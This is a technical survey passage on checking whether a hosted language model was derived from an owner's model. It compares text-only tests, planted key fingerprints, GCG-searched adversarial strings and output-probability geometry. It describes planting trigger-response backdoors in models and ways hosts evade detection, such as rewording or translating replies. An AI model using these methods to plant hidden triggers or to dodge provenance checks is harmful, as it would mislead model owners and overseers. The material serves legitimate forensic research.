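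A text API doesn't return derivatives, so ZeroPrint estimates them by replacing words. The owner takes two code-completion tasks and makes four variants of each by replacing some words with near-synonyms. The owner then sends each of the ten prompts to the model 20 times, 200 queries in all. A separate sentence-embedding model converts every prompt and reply into a vector of 768 numbers that represents its meaning. From these vectors, the owner fits the matrix, called the Jacobian, that best predicts the change in the reply from the change in the prompt. The owner compares two models by measuring the correlation between their matrices.

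The owner fits each matrix, which has about 590,000 entries, to only four observed changes. Ridge regression makes this possible by favouring small entries when many matrices would fit the data. The result is better understood as a compact record of those changes than as an accurate derivative.

On LeaFBench, ZeroPrint did only slightly better than the earlier text-only methods. It had an AUC of 0.720 and flagged 36.6 per cent of derived models at a 1 per cent false positive rate. Using 14 variants per task instead of four raised the AUC to 0.778 but tripled the number of queries. Sending each prompt only once lowered the AUC to 0.607, because random variation between replies hid much of the effect of the changed words.

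### Making a model choose a particular wrong answer

Free text is hard to compare because a model can express one answer in many ways. Wu, Bai and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* by asking multiple-choice questions and telling the model to reply with a single letter from A to D. Any other reply counts as a miss.

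The questions come from MMLU, a public collection of exam questions on many subjects. For each one, the owner notes which letter their model normally chooses and picks the letter it considers least likely as the target. GCG then searches for a string of 20 tokens that makes the model choose the target when the string comes before the question. Wu and colleagues measure the strength of the switch in log-odds. If $q$ is the probability that the owner's model gives the target letter, then $L = \log\frac{q}{1-q}$, and the margin of an item is

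$$\Gamma = \min\{L_{\text{with string}},\; -L_{\text{without string}}\}.$$

A margin of 2 means the target has a probability of at least 0.88 with the string and at most 0.12 without it. The search stops once it reaches the required margin, because very strong strings also start to change the answers of unrelated models.

The finished test consists of 20 queries, five each from chemistry, engineering, health and physics. The owner counts the target letters in the replies and claims the model if the count reaches a cutoff fixed in advance. Wu and colleagues built a test for each of four models and ran each test on 9 to 16 derived models and 8 to 11 independent ones. The AUC was 1 for three of the four and 0.944 for Llama 3, averaging 0.986. Using strings that carry over to derived models makes a large difference. On 16 models derived from Mistral 7B, this test always produced at least five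 hits, while TRAP produced none on 15 of them.

Like PROSE, the test responds to imitation. Wu and colleagues trained a Llama 2 model on 2,472 of Mistral's answers to ordinary multiple-choice questions, none of which contained a fingerprint string. This training raised the Llama model's score from below most independent models (AUC 0.31) to above most of them (0.88), although it had received none of Mistral's weights.

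### Why a guessing model is the wrong baseline

With four options, it is tempting to assume that an independent model has a 25 per cent chance of a hit on each item. The probability of 12 or more hits out of 20 would then be

$$\Pr(X \ge 12) = \sum_{k=12}^{20}\binom{20}{k}\,0.25^k\,0.75^{20-k} \approx 0.0009,$$

or about one independent model in 1,100. An owner might therefore choose 12 as the cutoff. Wu and colleagues' scores for individual models show how that would have worked out.

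| Owner's model | Its own hits | Hits by derived models | Hits by independent models | Derived models with 12 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, chat version | 20 | 7–20 | 0–5 | 5 of 9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, base version | 18 | 8–20 | 6–7 | 7 of 13 |
| Llama 3 8B | 13 | 6–13 | 3–7 | 1 of 13 |
| Mistral 7B | 12 | 5–12 | 2–4 | 2 of 16 |

A cutoff of 12 hits flags no independent model but misses 36 of the 51 derived ones. A cutoff of five would have separated the two groups perfectly for Mistral, even though a model that only guessed would average five hits. For the base version of Qwen3, the same cutoff would have wrongly flagged every independent model in the table.

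Real models don't pick answers at random. A model that can answer the original question correctly will usually do so and miss the target, which pushes its score below 25 per cent. Other effects raise scores. The string may disrupt unrelated models' answers in the same way, and a disrupted model may favour one letter, which gives it a hit wherever that letter is the target. The target can also be the correct answer, if the owner's model got the original question wrong. These effects can act on many models at once. All seven independent models in the Qwen3 base test had six or seven hits, which would happen only about once in 7,000 times if each picked answers at random.

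The owner therefore has to run the finished items on independent models and set the cutoff from their scores before querying the suspect service. A handful of models is too few. If none of seven independent models reaches the cutoff, the true false positive rate could still be as high as 35 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Showing that it is below 1 per cent at the same confidence would take 299 independent models with no false matches, and models that share training data or ancestry would provide less evidence.

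An owner also has to calibrate the cutoff for the way the service runs the model. When Wu and colleagues queried a Llama 3 chat model through the OpenRouter gateway, it gave the target answer only 29 per cent of the time. Three unrelated models on the same gateway scored between 0 and 12 per cent, so Llama 3 still ranked above all of them, giving an AUC of 1. But several unrelated models had reached 35 per cent in the laboratory test for Llama 3, and an owner who had set the cutoff above that level would have missed their own model on the gateway.

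### Mistakes the model already makes

GCG took about 20 minutes to produce one item in Wu and colleagues' setup, and its strings look like gibberish. An owner can avoid both problems by looking for questions that the model already gets wrong in an unusual way. In *Stemma*, Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) describe a model as dividing all possible questions into *decision regions*, one for each answer. Fine-tuning moves the boundaries between regions, so a question near a boundary may get a new answer, while one far from any boundary will probably keep its answer.

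Stemma selects its questions from 3,000 MMLU items. It asks the owner's model each question four times, rotating the options so that each appears once under every letter, and keeps the questions on which the model consistently picks one option. This removes choices that depend on a preference for a letter. The chosen option must also be much more probable than the runner-up, which suggests that the question is far from a decision boundary. The choice must be wrong, and an unrelated model, Phi-3.5-mini, must rarely make it. The 40 highest-ranked questions form the fingerprint. Selecting them takes about four and a half minutes.

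To check a suspect model, the owner first sends a few extra questions to find out which wording of the instructions gets usable answers from the service. The owner then sends all 40 questions in each of the four orders and calculates the share of the 160 replies that match the recorded choices.

In one example, selecting the questions made a related model much easier to tell from an unrelated one. On 40 random questions, the chat version of Qwen2.5-7B agreed with its base model on 32, and the unrelated Qwen3-1.7B agreed with that base model on 21. On 40 selected questions, the chat version agreed on 39 and the unrelated model on 10. Related models also agree more often on random questions, but unrelated models agree on so many of them that the difference is hard to see.

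Zhang and colleagues tested Stemma on 56 public models in seven families, which gave 98 related pairs and 672 unrelated ones. Its AUC was 0.967, and it flagged 87.8 per cent of related pairs at a 1 per cent false positive rate. On the same pairs, LLMmap, ZeroPrint, LLMPrint and Model Provenance Testing flagged between 7 and 19 per cent. When the researchers varied the system prompts, sampling settings and retrieval of chat models in a second experiment, Stemma flagged 93.5 per cent of related pairs.

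With 672 unrelated pairs, a 1 per cent false positive rate allows only six false matches. The estimate therefore depends on a few pairs, and many of the pairs involve the same models. Zhang and colleagues also count any two members of a family as a correct match, so if the source is a chat model, matching it to its parent or a sibling counts as a success. The 87.8 per cent is therefore the rate at which Stemma recognises a family. An owner who wants to show that a host took their fine-tuned version of an open model would need questions that the open model answers differently.

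### Scoring the suspect model's text with other models

*From Textual Outputs to Probabilistic Signatures* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) presents Token-Level Probability Fingerprinting (TOPF), which uses the full text of a model's replies, whereas multiple-choice tests discard nearly all of it. The owner asks the suspect model to solve ordinary problems in mathematics, logic or programming, then runs the replies through their own model and records the log-probability of every token. Unlike tests that read log-probabilities from the suspect's API, TOPF needs only text from the host, because all the probabilities come from models on the owner's computers.

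The idea is that a derived model tends to choose words to which the original also assigns high probability, even though random sampling produces a different text each time. But a high probability may only mean that the text is predictable, so the owner also scores the same replies with three public reference models unrelated to the dispute. If all four models predict a passage well, it reveals little about where the text came from. A passage that the owner's model predicts much better than the others do is more informative.

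The log-probabilities form a table with one row per scoring model and one column per token. A small neural network, the encoder, converts this table into a vector. Yang and colleagues train it on text from the owner's model and the reference models, so that texts by the same model get similar vectors and texts by different models get dissimilar ones. The average vector for each model is its centre. If $z$ is the average vector of the suspect's replies and $c_s$ is the centre of the owner's model, the final score is

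$$\text{Score} = \text{sim}(z,c_s)\cdot\frac{e^{\kappa\,\text{sim}(z,c_s)}}{\sum_m e^{\kappa\,\text{sim}(z,c_m)}},$$

where sim is cosine similarity, $\kappa$ is a constant and the sum includes the owner's model and all the reference models. A suspect model gets a high score only if it is close to the owner's model and closer to it than to the others.

Yang and colleagues tested TOPF on three reasoning models and on three ordinary chat models prompted to reason step by step. They used 20 queries per check and measured how many derived models TOPF flagged at a 3 per cent false positive rate.

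| Owner's model | AUC | Derived models flagged | Accuracy with a fixed threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.946 | 92.6% | 95.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.961 | 88.9% | 93.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.987 | 90.2% | 95.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.822 | 54.2% | 81.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.000 | 100% | 89.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.985 | 86.7% | 89.6% |

For the last column, the researchers set the threshold halfway between the average scores of derived and independent models in one part of the collection and applied it to the rest. Even for Qwen2.5-7B, where TOPF had ranked every derived model above every independent one, this threshold was wrong about one time in nine. A midpoint between averages also doesn't specifically limit false accusations, so an owner would do better to set the threshold from the highest scores of independent models.

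TOPF is less sensitive to random sampling than methods that compare texts directly, and its scores held up well under quantization and retrieval. Fine-tuning and merging weakened them, because both change the probabilities that the test relies on. On Llama-3.1-8B, the older TRAP did better than TOPF, flagging 73.7 per cent. Reducing the number of queries from 20 to three lowered TOPF's detection rate for Qwen3-8B from 88.9 to 68.5 per cent. The number of reference models mattered less, and for two of the three reasoning models, using one reference model gave a higher AUC than using three.

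Yang and colleagues describe TOPF as approaching white-box performance. Its AUC was higher than that of HuRef, which uses the model's weights, for five of the six models. But HuRef scored only 0.90 to 0.96 in this experiment, compared with 0.994 on LeaFBench. The comparison shows only that TOPF beat one way of using the weights on this collection of models. White-box access can't be worse than text alone, because an inspector who has the weights can also generate text and run TOPF on it.

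### How far the results can be compared

The newer methods appear to have closed most of the gap that LeaFBench revealed, but only ZeroPrint's designers tested on that benchmark. The other three papers also compare their methods with ZeroPrint, whose AUC varied with the choice of test. It was 0.720 on LeaFBench, 0.617 in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, between 0.69 and 0.83 in Yang and colleagues', and 0.913 on average in Wu and colleagues'. A method that scores 0.95 on one collection of models may therefore be no better than one that scores 0.85 on another. The evidence at a low false positive rate is strongest for Stemma, because Wu and colleagues report no error rates at a fixed cutoff and Yang and colleagues allow three times as many false positives.

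Part of the variation comes from the format of the prompt. In Zhang and colleagues' main experiment, the owner fingerprinted the base models with plain text, but many of the suspect models received the questions inside a chat template. The older methods did little better than chance on those suspect models. One older method, Model Provenance Testing, compares the next tokens that two models produce. Its overall AUC rose from 0.556 to 0.988 when the researchers sent plain text to every model. The suspect models had kept the behaviour that the test measures, but the chat template had hidden it. The new AUC was higher than Stemma's 0.965, although Stemma still flagged more related pairs at a 1 per cent false positive rate (89.8 per cent, against 81.6 per cent for the best older method).

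## What does control over the input format add?

Zhang and colleagues ran all the models themselves, so they could send plain text to every one. An owner testing someone else's service can do this only with input-format control, the ability to set the exact token sequence the model receives.

### One question, three inputs

Suppose an owner trains a model to answer the bare question "What is the official language of Germany?" with "Deutsch", and later sends this question to a suspect service. The host determines what the model actually receives.

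| Input | Before the question | After the question |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | nothing | nothing |
| Standard chat template | a marker that opens the system's turn; "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. You are a helpful assistant."; a marker that closes the turn; a marker that opens the user's turn | a marker that closes the user's turn; a marker that opens the assistant's turn |
| Host's system prompt | the same markers, around "You are an AI assistant that always answers like a pirate." | the same markers |

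The chat template of the Qwen2.5 chat models inserts the sentence about Qwen whenever the caller supplies no system message. The pirate instruction is one of seven system prompts that Russinovich and colleagues used to test their Chain & Hash fingerprints.

Let $q$ be the question, $a$ and $b$ the tokens before and after it, and $r$ the planted response. Training raised $p(r \mid q)$, but the service draws its reply from $p(\cdot \mid a, q, b)$. The probability of $r$ can differ widely between the two because a model computes each prediction from all the preceding tokens. Inside the chat template, the reply follows a marker instead of a question mark, and chat training makes the model likely to start a full sentence there, such as "The official language of Germany is German." The pirate prompt can also make the planted response less likely, because the model has been trained to follow such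 instructions.

The input format can greatly change how often the same weights give the planted response. In an invented example, the planted token has a probability of 0.9 after the bare question, which is odds of 9 to 1. If the chat template lowers the token's logit by 2 relative to the other tokens, the odds shrink by a factor of $e^2 \approx 7.4$ and the probability drops to 0.55. If the pirate instruction lowers the logit by another 4, the probability drops to 0.02.

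Chain & Hash counts a match only if the reply begins with the planted response, so if that response is "Deutsch", the reply "Arr, they speak Deutsch" would not match. The owner could accept the word anywhere in the reply, but then an unrelated model that writes "German (Deutsch)" would also match.

### What the owner can fix

A raw completion endpoint removes the whole template, so the model receives the question exactly as it appeared in the owner's training. This is most useful when the host has fine-tuned the model on a template that the owner doesn't know. An owner who planted the fingerprint in a chat format can type that format in the raw string, provided the host's software converts typed markers into the proper tokens.

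Controlling the system prompt lets an owner remove competing instructions about style, format and subject. Leaving the field empty may not be enough, as the Qwen2.5 template shows. An owner who supplies a system prompt at least knows what text the model received, and can calibrate the test on their own model with the same text.

Prefilling the reply removes greetings, refusals and prefixes such as "ANSWER:". In the Germany example, the owner could prefill "The official language of Germany is" and read only the next word. The prefilled text is also part of the model's input, so the owner should check beforehand that the planted response still appears after it.

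An owner who controls the input format often also wants to control the sampling settings, which are separate from the token sequence. Setting the temperature to zero removes the random draw, though the draw seems to do little harm to planted keys. *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* queried twelve fine-tuned models ten times each at a temperature of 0.7, to imitate an API whose callers cannot change the temperature. On average, between 87.5 and 100 per cent of the keys still worked, depending on the model.

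Temperature matters more to tests that compare distributions of answers. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) describes a way to check whether a service runs the model it claims to. The verifier collects one-token answers from the service and compares their frequencies with those from a trusted copy of the model. A different temperature changes the frequencies even if the weights are identical. *FLIPS* is designed to identify 237 combinations of model, system prompt, temperature and quantization. Without a system prompt, it identified 97.7 per cent of cases correctly at temperature 0.4 and 71.5 per cent at temperature 1. But most of its errors were mix-ups between configurations of the same model, which would not mislead an owner who only wants to know which model the host is running.

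Some checks can work better at temperatures above zero. When Sun and colleagues tested Gloaguen and colleagues' watermark on Llama-3.2-3B, the check passed at temperatures of 0.7 and 1 but failed at 0.4 and at zero, where the model always chooses the most likely token. A watermark that makes some words slightly more likely will show up in random sampling, but it often won't change which word is most likely. Each of these results comes from a single pass-or-fail test, so the pattern needs confirmation.

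### How much a wrapper can hide

For API checks, Instructional Fingerprinting recommends putting the keys in a dialogue instead of sending them bare. On the four models tested both ways, further training left 32 to 44 per cent of the bare keys working, compared with 92 to 100 per cent of those in a dialogue.

The two versions differed in more than format. The dialogue version also used response-only training and different regularising samples, and it was tested against three fine-tuning datasets instead of five. In exploratory runs on LLaMA2-7B, the response-only training and the dialogue both improved survival. The dialogue was also easier to learn, with a training loss that started at around 1, compared with more than 3 for the bare key.

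A dialogue key that lasts through fine-tuning can still fail when the host adds its own prompt formatting. The key contains a system prompt and speaker labels adapted from a chat model called Vicuna. An ordinary chat service places all of this inside the user's turn, after the host's system prompt. Russinovich and colleagues planted ten Instructional Fingerprinting keys in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The keys worked well with no system prompt or with "You are a helpful AI assistant." An instruction to answer courteously reduced the probability of the planted response to below 0.04, and the other system prompts tested reduced it to below 0.0001.

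Chain & Hash had the same weakness when its training data contained no varied system prompts. The seven test prompts included a pirate prompt, a snarky persona, a fixed opening sentence and an instruction to refuse any question that wasn't about the weather. Some prompts made detection moderately worse, but the pirate and weather prompts made it fail on every model. Russinovich and colleagues then had GPT-4 write a variety of system prompts, and trained the models to give the planted response to each key whichever prompt came before it.

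After this training, keys made of ten random tokens produced the planted response with a probability above 99 per cent under all seven prompts. Keys written as natural questions averaged 82.8 per cent and varied more. The owner needs two different matches to claim the model. With random keys, one trial was always enough for a 99 per cent chance of getting both. To reach that chance, natural questions took 1.7 trials on average and 21 in the worst case, Phi-3-mini behind the pirate prompt.

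Sun and colleagues tried four other system prompts on three models, giving twelve tests of each fingerprint. Chain & Hash passed all twelve, Instructional Fingerprinting passed eleven, and Nasery and colleagues' plausible responses passed one. The result for Instructional Fingerprinting looks much better than Russinovich and colleagues' result, but Sun and colleagues' rule for success was lenient, and their prompts may have been milder. Russinovich and colleagues also found that the plausible responses did poorly, with the share of working keys falling from 100 per cent to below 10 per cent under instructions about style.

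Natural fingerprints can be just as sensitive. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SRAF*, use GCG, the search algorithm behind TRAP, to find strings that make Llama-2-7B give a chosen reply. To make the strings less dependent on one format, they search with several related models $M_i$ and several chat templates $t_j$ at once. For a prompt $x$ and a target reply $y$, the search looks for the string $s$ that maximises the average

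$$\frac{1}{NK}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\log p(y \mid x, s; M_i, t_j).$$

They then put nine system prompts in front of the strings, including tax adviser, hiking expert and Shakespeare personas. The table gives the share of strings for which the unmodified Llama-2-7B gave the chosen reply.

| Search used | No added system prompt | Average over nine prompts | Worst prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B only | 78% | 26% | 18% |
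| Llama-2-7B and a related model | 83% | 35% | 22% |
| Llama-2-7B with several templates | 90% | 48% | 26% |
| Llama-2-7B and a pruned version, with two templates | 98% | 86% | 72% |

The model is the same throughout, so the system prompt causes the drop within each row from the first column to the others. Strings found by searching with one model and one template lost two thirds of their effect. Strings from the best search lost about an eighth, on prompts that the search hadn't used. Changing the temperature had little effect on these strings, which still worked more than 90 per cent of the time at 0.9.

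### The same test with and without a template

Zhang and colleagues measured most directly what raw input adds. They ran five tests twice on the same 56 models, first in each model's recommended format, usually a chat template, and then with raw text throughout.

| Method | AUC, recommended format | AUC, raw | Flagged at 1% false positives, recommended format | Flagged at 1% false positives, raw |
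|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model Provenance Testing | 0.556 | 0.988 | 19.4% | 81.6% |
| ZeroPrint | 0.617 | 0.807 | 19.4% | 13.3% |
| LLMPrint | 0.516 | 0.625 | 7.1% | 8.2% |
| LLMmap | 0.665 | 0.652 | 10.2% | 4.1% |
| Stemma | 0.967 | 0.965 | 87.8% | 89.8% |

Raw input greatly improved only one of the five tests, Model Provenance Testing. This test uses a single next token after each of 5,000 sentences, and a chat template changes the task from continuing a sentence to answering a message. Part of the problem was the mismatch between fingerprints taken with raw input and suspect models queried through a chat template. But raw input also raised detection from 32.7 to 93.9 per cent when the owner's model was a chat model, although most of those comparisons had used chat templates on both sides. This may be because unrelated chat models begin their answers in similar ways.

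Stemma gained almost nothing because it reduces each reply to a choice among four options, and the format has little effect on that choice. LLMmap got worse, especially when the owner's model was a chat model (38.8 per cent flagged in the recommended format, 10.2 per cent with raw text). It classifies a model's replies to questions, and raw text probably made those replies less like the ones its classifier was trained on. An owner who controls the format is therefore better off using the one that suits the test, which may not be raw text.

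The evidence is less direct for planted fingerprints. Russinovich and colleagues fine-tuned a fingerprinted Llama-3-8B base model on Alpaca and then on medical conversations, and let the owner adjust the format of the keys. After the Alpaca stage, natural questions needed two trials. The paper gives no black-box figures for the same fine-tuned models, so this experiment doesn't show how much the adjustment helped. A system prompt telling the model to begin every answer with "ANSWER:" raised the number of trials from two to 270, which is why an owner would want to control the system prompt as well as the template.

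### Telling a hidden fingerprint from a missing one

If an owner's keys fail in a chat but work as raw input, the fingerprint is in the weights and the wrapper was preventing the keys from working. If they fail both ways, the owner can rule out the wrapper as the cause. The model may be independent, fine-tuning may have erased the fingerprint, or the host may be changing the replies.

Format control therefore makes a failed test more informative. Suppose that an owner thinks there is an even chance that a suspect model is derived from theirs. Through the chat interface, their test catches 40 per cent of derived models, because wrappers often hide the fingerprint. With raw input it catches 90 per cent. Both versions wrongly flag 0.1 per cent of independent models. After a failed chat test, the probability that the model is derived is still

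$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.6}{0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.999} \approx 0.38.$$

After a failed raw test it is 0.09. A successful test is strong evidence in either case, so an owner whose keys already work through the chat interface has little reason to ask for more control.

This reasoning assumes that the host passes the input to the model unchanged and returns what the model wrote. Controlling the input format doesn't let the owner stop the host from changing the output. When Russinovich and colleagues had GPT-4o reword a fingerprinted model's answers, the share of matching keys fell from 99 to 20 per cent, or two keys out of ten, which only just met their cutoff. Rewording the questions left 79 per cent matching.

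Sun and colleagues defeated Instructional Fingerprinting and the plausible responses on all three models by translating replies into another language and back. The same attack defeated Chain & Hash and the watermark on one model each. Raw input would not have prevented any of these failures, because the translation happened after the model had answered. It also would not help against a host that returns one fixed answer to every query.

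A host can also offer an endpoint labelled "raw completion" and still add a template or reword the text before passing it to the model. The owner can roughly check for this by sending half a sentence. A model that receives only that text will usually continue it, whereas a model behind a chat template is more likely to comment on it or ask what the user wants. This check can reveal changes the host hasn't tried to hide, but a host that wanted to deceive the owner could imitate a continuation.

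### When the host refuses

Format control requires no preparation before release, so it can help with a fingerprint that the owner planted years ago or found only after the theft. But the host has to provide it. An owner who expects the host to refuse can instead build a fingerprint that still works inside wrappers, though this adds training time, side effects or false positives.

Russinovich and colleagues took between 70 and 611 minutes to plant Chain & Hash with random keys in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using a machine with eight graphics processors. Six varied system prompts were enough for random keys, but keys that were natural questions needed more. On the chat models, scores for following instructions changed by less than 1.5 per cent, and the largest loss on any benchmark was 3.2 per cent, in mathematics. Fewer than 1 per cent of ordinary questions triggered a planted response when a system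 prompt was present.

Training a model to ignore its system prompt for certain questions can affect other questions too. Nasery and colleagues' software has an option that plants keys inside a chat template. When Russinovich and colleagues switched it on, the share of keys that worked under style instructions rose from below 10 per cent to about 90 per cent. But the model no longer followed system prompts reliably on ordinary questions. A host and the owner's legitimate customers would probably notice this.

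SRAF does not change the model, so it avoids these side effects, but its more tolerant strings also work slightly more often on unrelated models. The average rate rose from 0.3 to 3.5 per cent, and the highest, on Qwen2.5-7B, was 8 per cent. The owner can compensate by requiring more matches. If ten strings match independently, requiring at least three matches would flag Qwen2.5-7B 4 per cent of the time. Requiring at least five would lower this to 0.06 per cent and, at the 86 per cent average in the table, would still catch an unmodified copy 99.9 per cent of the time. Fine-tuning is a bigger problem. On CodeLlama, a version of Llama 2 trained further on code, only 12 per cent of the best strings worked. Wang and colleagues also warn that their handful of templates cannot cover every wrapper a host might write.

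A fingerprint that doesn't depend on exact tokens avoids much of the difficulty. PROSE, which puts its signal into sentence structure, passed all twelve of Sun and colleagues' system-prompt tests. Gloaguen and colleagues report that their watermark survived all 25 ordinary deployment conditions they tried. Sun and colleagues tested a version of that watermark that marked answers to mathematics questions, and it passed nine of the twelve system-prompt tests. All three failures were on Llama-3.2-3B, where low temperatures had also hidden the watermark.

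## What do output probabilities add?

Even with full control over the input, an owner who sees only text learns which token the service sampled but not how probable it was. Suppose a model gives "cat" a probability of 0.40 and "dog" a probability of 0.30 as the first word of its reply. If the API returns probabilities, a single query shows that "cat" is more likely. With text alone, the owner has to send the same prompt many times and count how often each word comes first.

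To work out how many replies this takes, keep a running total that rises by 1 for each "cat", falls by 1 for each "dog" and otherwise stays the same. If the two probabilities are $p$ and $q$, each reply changes the total by $p-q=0.1$ on average, with a variance of $p+q-(p-q)^2=0.69$. After $n$ replies, the total is roughly normally distributed around $0.1n$ with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.69n}$. It has a 99 per cent chance of being above zero when its mean is 2.326 standard deviations above zero, so

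$$0.1\,n = 2.326\sqrt{0.69\,n}, \qquad n = 2.326^2\cdot\frac{0.69}{0.1^2} \approx 370.$$

The number grows quickly as the gap narrows. For probabilities of 0.35 and 0.34, the owner would need about 37,000 replies.

But a provenance test combines many such comparisons, so it can tolerate mistakes in some of them. Output probabilities might therefore reduce the number of queries the test needs without helping it detect many more derived models.

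### The same test with and without probabilities

Hu and colleagues measured the difference directly by running their test, LLMPrint, under both kinds of access. The test has 300 prompts, each paired with two words of the same kind, such as two animals or two colours. Every prompt starts with the instruction "Randomly output a word from your vocabulary" and ends with 20 tokens that the owner finds using GCG, the search algorithm behind TRAP. If $z^+$ and $z^-$ are the logits of the two words, the search minimises

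$$-\log\sigma(z^+-z^-)+\alpha\,|z^+-z^-|+\beta\max\Big(0,\;\log\!\!\sum_{\text{other tokens}}\!\! e^{z_k}-z^+\Big),$$

where $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$. The first term rewards a preference for the first word, and the second penalises a strong preference either way. The third is zero once the first word is at least as likely as all tokens outside the pair combined. With the paper's setting of $\alpha=0.5$, the first two terms are smallest at an exact tie, so the search pushes the model towards a near-tie between its two likeliest words.

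This should work because an unrelated model is unlikely to be balanced at the same point. LLMPrint has to accept more changed answers than Stemma, which uses questions far from any boundary. On average, derived models disagreed with the owner's model on 40 per cent of the prompts. Unrelated models disagreed on 86 per cent, far more than the 50 per cent expected by chance.

For each prompt, the owner records a 1 if their model gives the first word at least as high a probability as the second, and a 0 otherwise. If the API returns probabilities, the owner can get the suspect model's bit with one query per prompt; if it returns only text, they send each prompt 100 times and count how often each word comes back. The suspect model's score is the share of its 300 bits that match the owner's. To set the cutoff, Hu and colleagues scored 13 unrelated models and flagged any suspect model that reached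 $\mu+1.64\sigma$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of those 13 scores. If the scores of independent models were normally distributed with that mean and standard deviation, 5 per cent would reach the cutoff by chance.

The table gives the share of derived models that the test flagged.

| Owner's model | Post-trained: probabilities | Post-trained: text | Quantized: probabilities | Quantized: text |
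|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.6% | 94.4% | 87.5% | 83.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 90.3% | 89.3% | 90.6% | 98.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 95.8% | 93.8% | 95.7% | 81.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 95.1% | 96.1% | 95.2% | 88.9% |
| SmolLM2-135M | 96.7% | 86.7% | 90.0% | 90.0% |

In total, the test caught 652 of 693 derived models with probabilities and 628 with text. Most of the difference comes from post-trained versions of SmolLM2, by far the smallest model, and quantized versions of Qwen3. Text did better in two of the ten comparisons. The false positive rate never exceeded 1.5 per cent. The test was also run on post-trained versions of two larger models. It flagged 92 per cent with probabilities and 90 per cent with text for the model with 14 billion weights, and 100 per cent with probabilities and 93 per cent with text for the model with 20 billion.

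The results are close because errors in reading single bits largely average out over 300 prompts. In the "cat" and "dog" example, 100 replies show the right preference nearly 90 per cent of the time. Probabilities mainly make the test faster. With them, it needs 300 queries instead of 30,000, and it took 14 seconds instead of 28 minutes on the same graphics card. Finding the prompts took about 60 hours on that card, but the owner has to do this only once.

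One result doesn't fit this account. When Hu and colleagues doubled the number of replies per prompt to 200, the false positive rate for Llama-3-8B rose to 9.3 per cent, which they attribute to chance agreement. But more replies should bring the text version closer to the version with exact probabilities, which flagged no unrelated model. An unreliable cutoff, based on only 13 models, seems a more likely cause.

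The comparison between the two kinds of access is more trustworthy than the detection rates, because both versions were tested on the same models. The unrelated models used to test each owner's model were all descendants of the other four owners' models, so the low false positive rates cover very few independent training runs. LLMPrint flagged fewer than one in ten related pairs in Zhang and colleagues' experiments with a different collection of models.

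LLMPrint works almost as well with only the top 20 probabilities. It caught 106 of 114 Llama-3-8B descendants this way, down from 107.

### The geometry of a model's outputs

Some tests need far more than 20 values, because they look for a pattern in the whole list of probabilities. In its last step, a model computes the logits $s=Wz$, where $z$ is a vector of $h$ numbers and $W$ is a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. In the Gemma model that *A Fingerprint for Large Language Models* examines, $h$ is 2,048 and the vocabulary has 256,000 tokens, so all 256,000 logits depend on just 2,048 numbers.

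In a tiny model with a vocabulary of three tokens and $h=2$, for example, the logits for each prompt are a point in three-dimensional space, and all these points lie on one plane. Changing the prompt moves the point within the plane. The matrix $W$ determines the plane's tilt, so a separately trained model would almost certainly have a different tilt. In a real model, the plane becomes a subspace with $h$ dimensions.

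To test a suspect model, the owner measures how far its logits are from the nearest point that the owner's own matrix could produce:

$$d=\min_x\lVert s-Wx\rVert.$$

An API returns log-probabilities instead of logits, but at any given position the two differ by the same constant for every token. The owner can account for this by adding a column of ones to $W$.

The average distance was about 0.0001 for Gemma itself, which is rounding error, and about 550,000 for a newer version of Gemma. LoRA fine-tuning of Gemma's attention layers left the distance close to zero because it didn't change $W$. But LoRA fine-tuning of the last layer raised the distance to around 700,000, so distance alone could no longer identify the derived model.

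The paper's solution is to count how many dimensions a suspect model's output vectors add to the owner's subspace. LoRA adds a low-rank matrix to $W$, which can tilt the subspace in only a few directions. In the experiments, 300 output vectors from a model whose last layer had been fine-tuned with LoRA added between 11 and 22 dimensions, while vectors from the newer Gemma added 300. The experiments covered only LoRA, and fine-tuning that changes every weight in $W$ could tilt the subspace in all directions. The paper also leaves open whether the newer Gemma was trained from scratch or from the older model's weights. If it was trained from the older weights, the test missed a derived model.

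Yang and colleagues compared the subspace test with their text-only method, TOPF, on two reasoning models. With probabilities for the whole vocabulary, the subspace test had an AUC of about 0.95, similar to TOPF's. With only the top 20 values, the subspace test did little better than guessing.

The drop occurs because the owner has too few equations. Each reported value gives one equation, and the unknowns are the $h$ entries of $x$ and the constant. Twenty equations with thousands of unknowns nearly always have an exact solution, so any model's output seems to fit the owner's subspace. The owner needs more than $h+1$ values from the same position before the test can rule out a model. LLMPrint needs the values of only two tokens per prompt, and its search has already pushed both tokens to the top of the list.

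Some APIs let an owner recover the missing values through *logit bias*, a setting that adds a chosen amount $b$ to the logits of particular tokens. A large $b$ can lift 19 chosen tokens into the top 20, next to the token that the model would normally favour. If that favourite is the reference token, the original probability of each lifted token is

$$p_i=e^{-b}\,\frac{p_i^{(b)}}{p_{\text{ref}}^{(b)}}\,p_{\text{ref}},$$

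where $(b)$ marks the values reported with the bias switched on. (The equation printed in the paper omits the factor $e^{-b}$.) Covering Gemma's whole vocabulary this way would take about 13,500 queries for a single position. But the owner needs only slightly more than 2,049 values, which would take around 110 queries.

*Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) uses a stricter geometric constraint. Nearly all current models rescale the hidden vector to a fixed length just before the last layer, placing it on a sphere. The last layer then stretches and rotates the sphere into an ellipsoid, which the paper calls an ellipse. In the three-token example, every output would lie on a single oval within the plane.

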